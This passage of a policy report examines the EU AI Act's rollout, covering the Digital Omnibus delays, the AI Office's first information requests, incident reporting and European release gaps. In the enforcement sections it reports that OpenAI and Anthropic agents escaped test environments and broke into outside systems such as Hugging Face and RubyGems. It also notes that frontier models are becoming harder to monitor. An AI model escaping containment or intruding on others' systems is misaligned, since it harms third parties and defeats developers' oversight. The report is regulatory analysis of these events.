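Pressure also came from people who thought the Commission had been too accommodating. During the drafting, the think tank interface (2025) argued that only strict third-party assessments could ensure the integrity of companies' safety work. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the working groups, complained that the March draft moved away from the spirit of the Act. After the final Code came out, five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to protest that it had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules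 on assessing and reducing risks. One of them was Axel Voss, even though he had criticised the Commission in 2022 for underestimating what the Act would cost start-ups.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The campaign had more success a year later, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus and postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Duties | Original start | Start requested in the letter | Start after the Omnibus |
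|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2027 | August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | August 2026 | August 2028 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Not stated separately | August 2028 |

Even there, industry got less than it wanted. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the German industry federation BDI had asked for at least 24 more months for both kinds of high-risk system. One kind got 16 months and the other got 12. BDI had also wanted new thresholds for systemic risk, but the compute threshold stayed at 10^25 operations.

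The adopted text changed almost nothing about model providers' compliance work, and all their dates stayed the same. The Commission lost its power to make the Code generally binding, but this matters mainly to companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did.

The main argument for a pause was that companies could not comply with rules nobody had explained. This argument became much weaker for models in July 2025, when the Code and the guidelines came out, but it still held for high-risk systems because the technical standards were missing. That is probably why the two were treated differently. The result suits many of the letter's signatories. For example, a company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model has until December 2027 to meet its own duties, while the developer of that model already has to supply it with documentation.

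## Enforcement since August 2026 and the timing of European releases

Since its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the European Commission has mostly requested information from companies. By 6 December it had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies and was considering its first formal investigations, but it had announced no fines or orders to restrict a model. Answering these requests takes staff time that the cost estimates described earlier do not include.

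### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent the first requests on Monday 24 August, according to Mätzler. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen's confirmation that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission gave the same number on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

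The requests covered four subjects:

| Subject | Who had to answer | What the Commission wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | More than 30 companies | How they comply with EU copyright rules |
| Security | Some developers of the most advanced models | How they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model |
| Outside evaluation | The same developers | How much access outside testers get, and what happens to their safety recommendations |
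| Monitoring | The same developers | How they track the use of a model after release |

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said that some developers had received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not replied to informal enquiries. A provider could therefore have avoided at least some of this work by publishing the summary and replying to the enquiries.

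The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. He writes that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models were covered, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

The Act lets the Commission set a separate deadline for each request, and Euractiv's report does not give the deadline for the August requests. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not answering. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can impose a fine for such a refusal alone, without finding anything wrong with the model.

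If three engineers and two lawyers spent a month on the safety questions, their time would cost about €140,000 at the salaries in the earlier cost illustration, or roughly 5% of the low-case cost for a frontier model. A developer with an up-to-date Framework and Model Report could take much of the answer from those documents. A developer that had never recorded how much access its outside testers received would have to find out, and its lawyers would have to check the answer carefully.

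The copyright requests may have had some effect. The AI Accountability Lab's count of training-data summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. But companies also released new models in those months, and the lab may have become better at finding summaries, so the requests probably explain only part of the increase.

### From questions to possible investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer the most questions, because their AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

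*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions probably take more work than the August ones. To count incidents, a company has to decide what qualifies as one and then search the logs of every test in which a model might have reached an outside system. To say where the EU was affected, it has to find out who owned the systems and where the systems were located. The question about monitoring concerns an unsolved research problem, so the companies may not have a settled answer.

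Uuk's newsletter is dated 24 November. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing replies from both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If these were replies to the latest questions, the companies had weeks rather than months to write them.

Stanciuc adds, citing Bloomberg, that formal probes could open as early as December. The requests are only a preliminary step, although some headlines called them an investigation. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, governs formal proceedings, including a company's access to the file and its written comments on preliminary findings. It also sets out the technical means by which a provider must give access to its model for evaluations. A company under investigation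 would need lawyers to handle the file and comments and engineers to provide model access, and it would pay for both even if the Commission eventually found no breach.

### Whether the duties cover models still in testing

The cases raise a legal question that could change the size of the burden. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told Euronews that it therefore does not cover the incidents. The Commission disagrees, maintaining that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

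The Commission reads the Act as requiring developers to assess risks, contain the model and watch for incidents while they are still experimenting, even with models they may never sell. Under the narrower reading, most of this is up to the company until release. A careful developer would want secure test environments anyway, but would not have to document them for a regulator.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The Act is a product law built around the moment when something goes on the market, and an agent that attacks a real company during a test does not fit that design well. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab suggested using the Code instead, in which both companies have promised to reassess their risks after a serious incident. He also wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require,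 such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem.

For now, the Commission relies partly on public pressure. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Pandit considers restricting a model's access to the market one of the Act's strongest tools but sees a weakness in it, because a provider can say it has already replaced the model. Losing an old model would do little harm to a company that replaces its flagship every few months.

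### The AI Office's staff and complaint channels

The AI Office is small for this task. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before enforcement began. In a parliamentary reply covered by Agence Europe, Virkkunen said the whole office had more than 140 people, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. The figures of 36 and more than 40 may describe the same unit at different times.

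If the safety duties apply to between 5 and 15 providers, as the Code's drafters assumed, 36 people amount to between two and seven per provider. That is enough to read a Model Report and ask questions about it, but probably not to repeat a large developer's tests. The office can get help from its Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts, appointed by the European Commission for renewable 24-month terms. It convened the panel for a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

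A small regulator can still impose a large burden. The AI Office needs an afternoon to write a question that may take a company weeks to answer. With few staff, it may also take longer to issue guidance or tell a company that its answer was sufficient. More staff could reduce the resulting uncertainty, but they could also ask more questions and run more tests.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for instance, computing power and evaluation results, so providers would have to supply evidence as well as descriptions.

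The AI Office has also opened three channels through which other people can start a case. They are described by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*:

- **Complaints:** any person or organisation can report a suspected breach in the areas that the AI Office alone supervises.
- **Downstream companies:** a business that builds on a model can complain about its developer's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity.
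- **Whistleblowers:** people who work with an AI provider can report breaches confidentially.

The complaint channel for downstream companies could matter most for everyday compliance. Until August 2026, a developer that ignored a customer's request for documentation risked little beyond annoying the customer. Now the customer can complain to the regulator, so the developer has more reason to pay people to answer promptly. Whistleblowers could also make it riskier for a developer to describe its safety programme more favourably than the staff who run it would.

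### The Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This was the first prominent test of the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without saying who was behind it. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI also filed a report with the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms the filing but does not give the day.

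The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches starts when the developer first reasonably suspects that its model was involved. If OpenAI suspected its agents on 16 July, it had to report by 21 July, the day it informed the public. If it made the connection only on 20 July, it had until 25 July. Outsiders cannot judge whether the report was on time without knowing when OpenAI filed it and when it first suspected its agents.

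Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, as 高 reports, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article whose original publisher is unclear, reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) confirms that senior officials spoke about the incidents that day, but not this remark.

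Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have told the AI Office shortly before its announcement on 21 July, while others in Brussels, including members of parliament, read about it online. Officials may also have first heard of the attack itself from Hugging Face's statement five days earlier.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, and a break-in at a software company doesn't clearly fit any of the Act's categories of harm, although the Code expressly lists serious cybersecurity breaches. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report, while Bastians and Herbosch think it did. Arnold and Llerena take the case as evidence that the law needs better information-sharing requirements.

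OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, in May 2026, they targeted RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. Independent security researchers disclosed the second incident on 11 September and said that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this claim, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

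Euractiv concludes that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That would explain the pattern, since Hugging Face was the most serious of the three. A narrow reading saves very little money. A first report can be short, and the Commission has stated that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The larger expense comes from the follow-up work and the questions the report raises. Lawyers may also worry about how a report would look in court.

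The incidents have already changed how OpenAI handles reporting. On 16 September it disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The Commission had warned the industry earlier that month to take incident reporting seriously, but OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, researchers and its own employees, so the cost of the new framework can't all be attributed to the Act.

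### Which products reached Europe late

Based on the work plan earlier in this report, the Code might delay a flagship model by about two weeks. Actual release dates are an obvious check on this estimate, but there is no convenient official record of them. Cornelißen cites a report by the German news site heise that the Commission would not tell journalists which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

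The table below therefore relies mainly on the companies' own announcements. It is a selection of well-known cases rather than a complete list.

| Product or model | First release | EU release | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, an assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days | Dispute with the Irish data protection authority over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
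| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | No specific law |
| Deep research, a ChatGPT feature | 2 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 3 days | No specific law |
| Llama 4, an open model from Meta | 5 April 2025 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents | Open-ended | "Unpredictable" regulation, in a 2024 statement on such models |
| AI Mode in Google Search | 20 May 2025 | October 2025, in some countries | About 140 days | No specific law |
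| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | None | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | None | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Same day | None | |
| Muse, Meta's personal agent | About September 2026 | Not by 30 November 2026 | Nearly three months or more | None known |

Nearly all the late arrivals are products built on a model, and most reached the EU before the duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025. The three flagship models released after that date reached the EU without delay. GPT-5 came out only five days after the duties began. In 2026, OpenAI had its EU training summary for GPT-6 Astra ready before the launch, which suggests it planned to sell the model in Europe from the start.

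Apple Intelligence became available on Macs in Europe months before it did on iPhones, which suggests that the Digital Markets Act caused the delay rather than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act places special duties on Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets but not on macOS, whereas an obstacle under the AI Act would have affected Macs too.

OpenAI initially withheld Sora and deep research from the EU and also from the UK and Switzerland, which do not apply the AI Act. The two countries' data protection laws resemble the EU's, so privacy may have played a part. OpenAI may also have wanted to limit demand at first, or have treated Europe as one region.

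The AI Act's duties probably don't explain why Google's AI Mode arrived late in Europe, even though it launched there after they began. Europeans could already use Gemini models in other Google products, so Google already had duties for those models. Search raises separate questions about competition and payments to news publishers.

Llama 4 is the clearest example of a developer withholding a model itself. Its licence gives no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with it. In July 2024, during its dispute over training on Europeans' data, Meta announced this policy for models that handle images as well as text. The AI Act may have added to Meta's caution, but the timing suggests that data protection was the main concern.

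The delay of Muse's EU launch is harder to explain, because nobody outside Meta and the Commission knows what they have discussed about it. A personal agent that acts through a user's accounts raises privacy questions, and the AI Act's rules for systems and for models could both apply to it. Meta's refusal to sign the Code is not enough reason to attribute the whole delay to the model rules.

Anthropic's restricted Mythos models do not belong in the table. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and the restriction applied everywhere, including the United States. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European rules are therefore a poor explanation for the limited release. Supplying a model to a few customers may still count as placing it on the market, which would trigger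 the full set of duties.

### What a gap in release dates can show

EU rules can delay a model's release without creating a gap between its American and European release dates. Suppose a model is ready for American customers on 1 June, but the extra work for the EU takes until 15 June. If the developer released the model in the US at once and in Europe when that work was done, the gap would be 14 days. If it held the model back everywhere until 15 June, there would be no gap, although the rules would have delayed the launch worldwide.

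Developers have good reasons to launch everywhere at once. They need only one marketing campaign, and many of their business customers have offices on both sides of the Atlantic. OpenAI finished GPT-6 Astra's training summary one day before release. That timing is equally consistent with OpenAI delaying the launch until the paperwork was done and with OpenAI setting the date months earlier and finishing the summary just in time.

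A simultaneous launch can hide a delay caused by European compliance work, but probably not a long one. If that work took two months longer than everything else, a developer in a close race would be strongly tempted to start selling in the US first. Three competitors each released a flagship model everywhere on the same day, which suggests that any extra wait was short enough to tolerate. It could still have been several days or a couple of weeks, and California's law or the companies' own policies would have required part of the testing anyway.

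In the first year, some developers avoided delaying releases by leaving compliance work unfinished. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-5.2, for example, was late, so it cannot have delayed the model's launch. Release dates from before August 2026 may therefore understate how long full compliance takes.

Late launches, by contrast, can make the Act's burden look heavier than it is. A company may need time to support more languages, add computing capacity or find local partners. It may also blame regulation because it wants the rules changed, or name the law that is easiest to criticise. An announcement that mentions "European regulation" could be referring to privacy, competition, copyright or AI rules, and often refers to several of them.

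Companies' internal schedules would be better evidence than public dates, because they would show how long the additional European work delayed the release of a finished model. Companies have not published these schedules, but the AI Office could reconstruct parts of them from Model Reports and notifications, and publish an average delay without revealing any company's plans.
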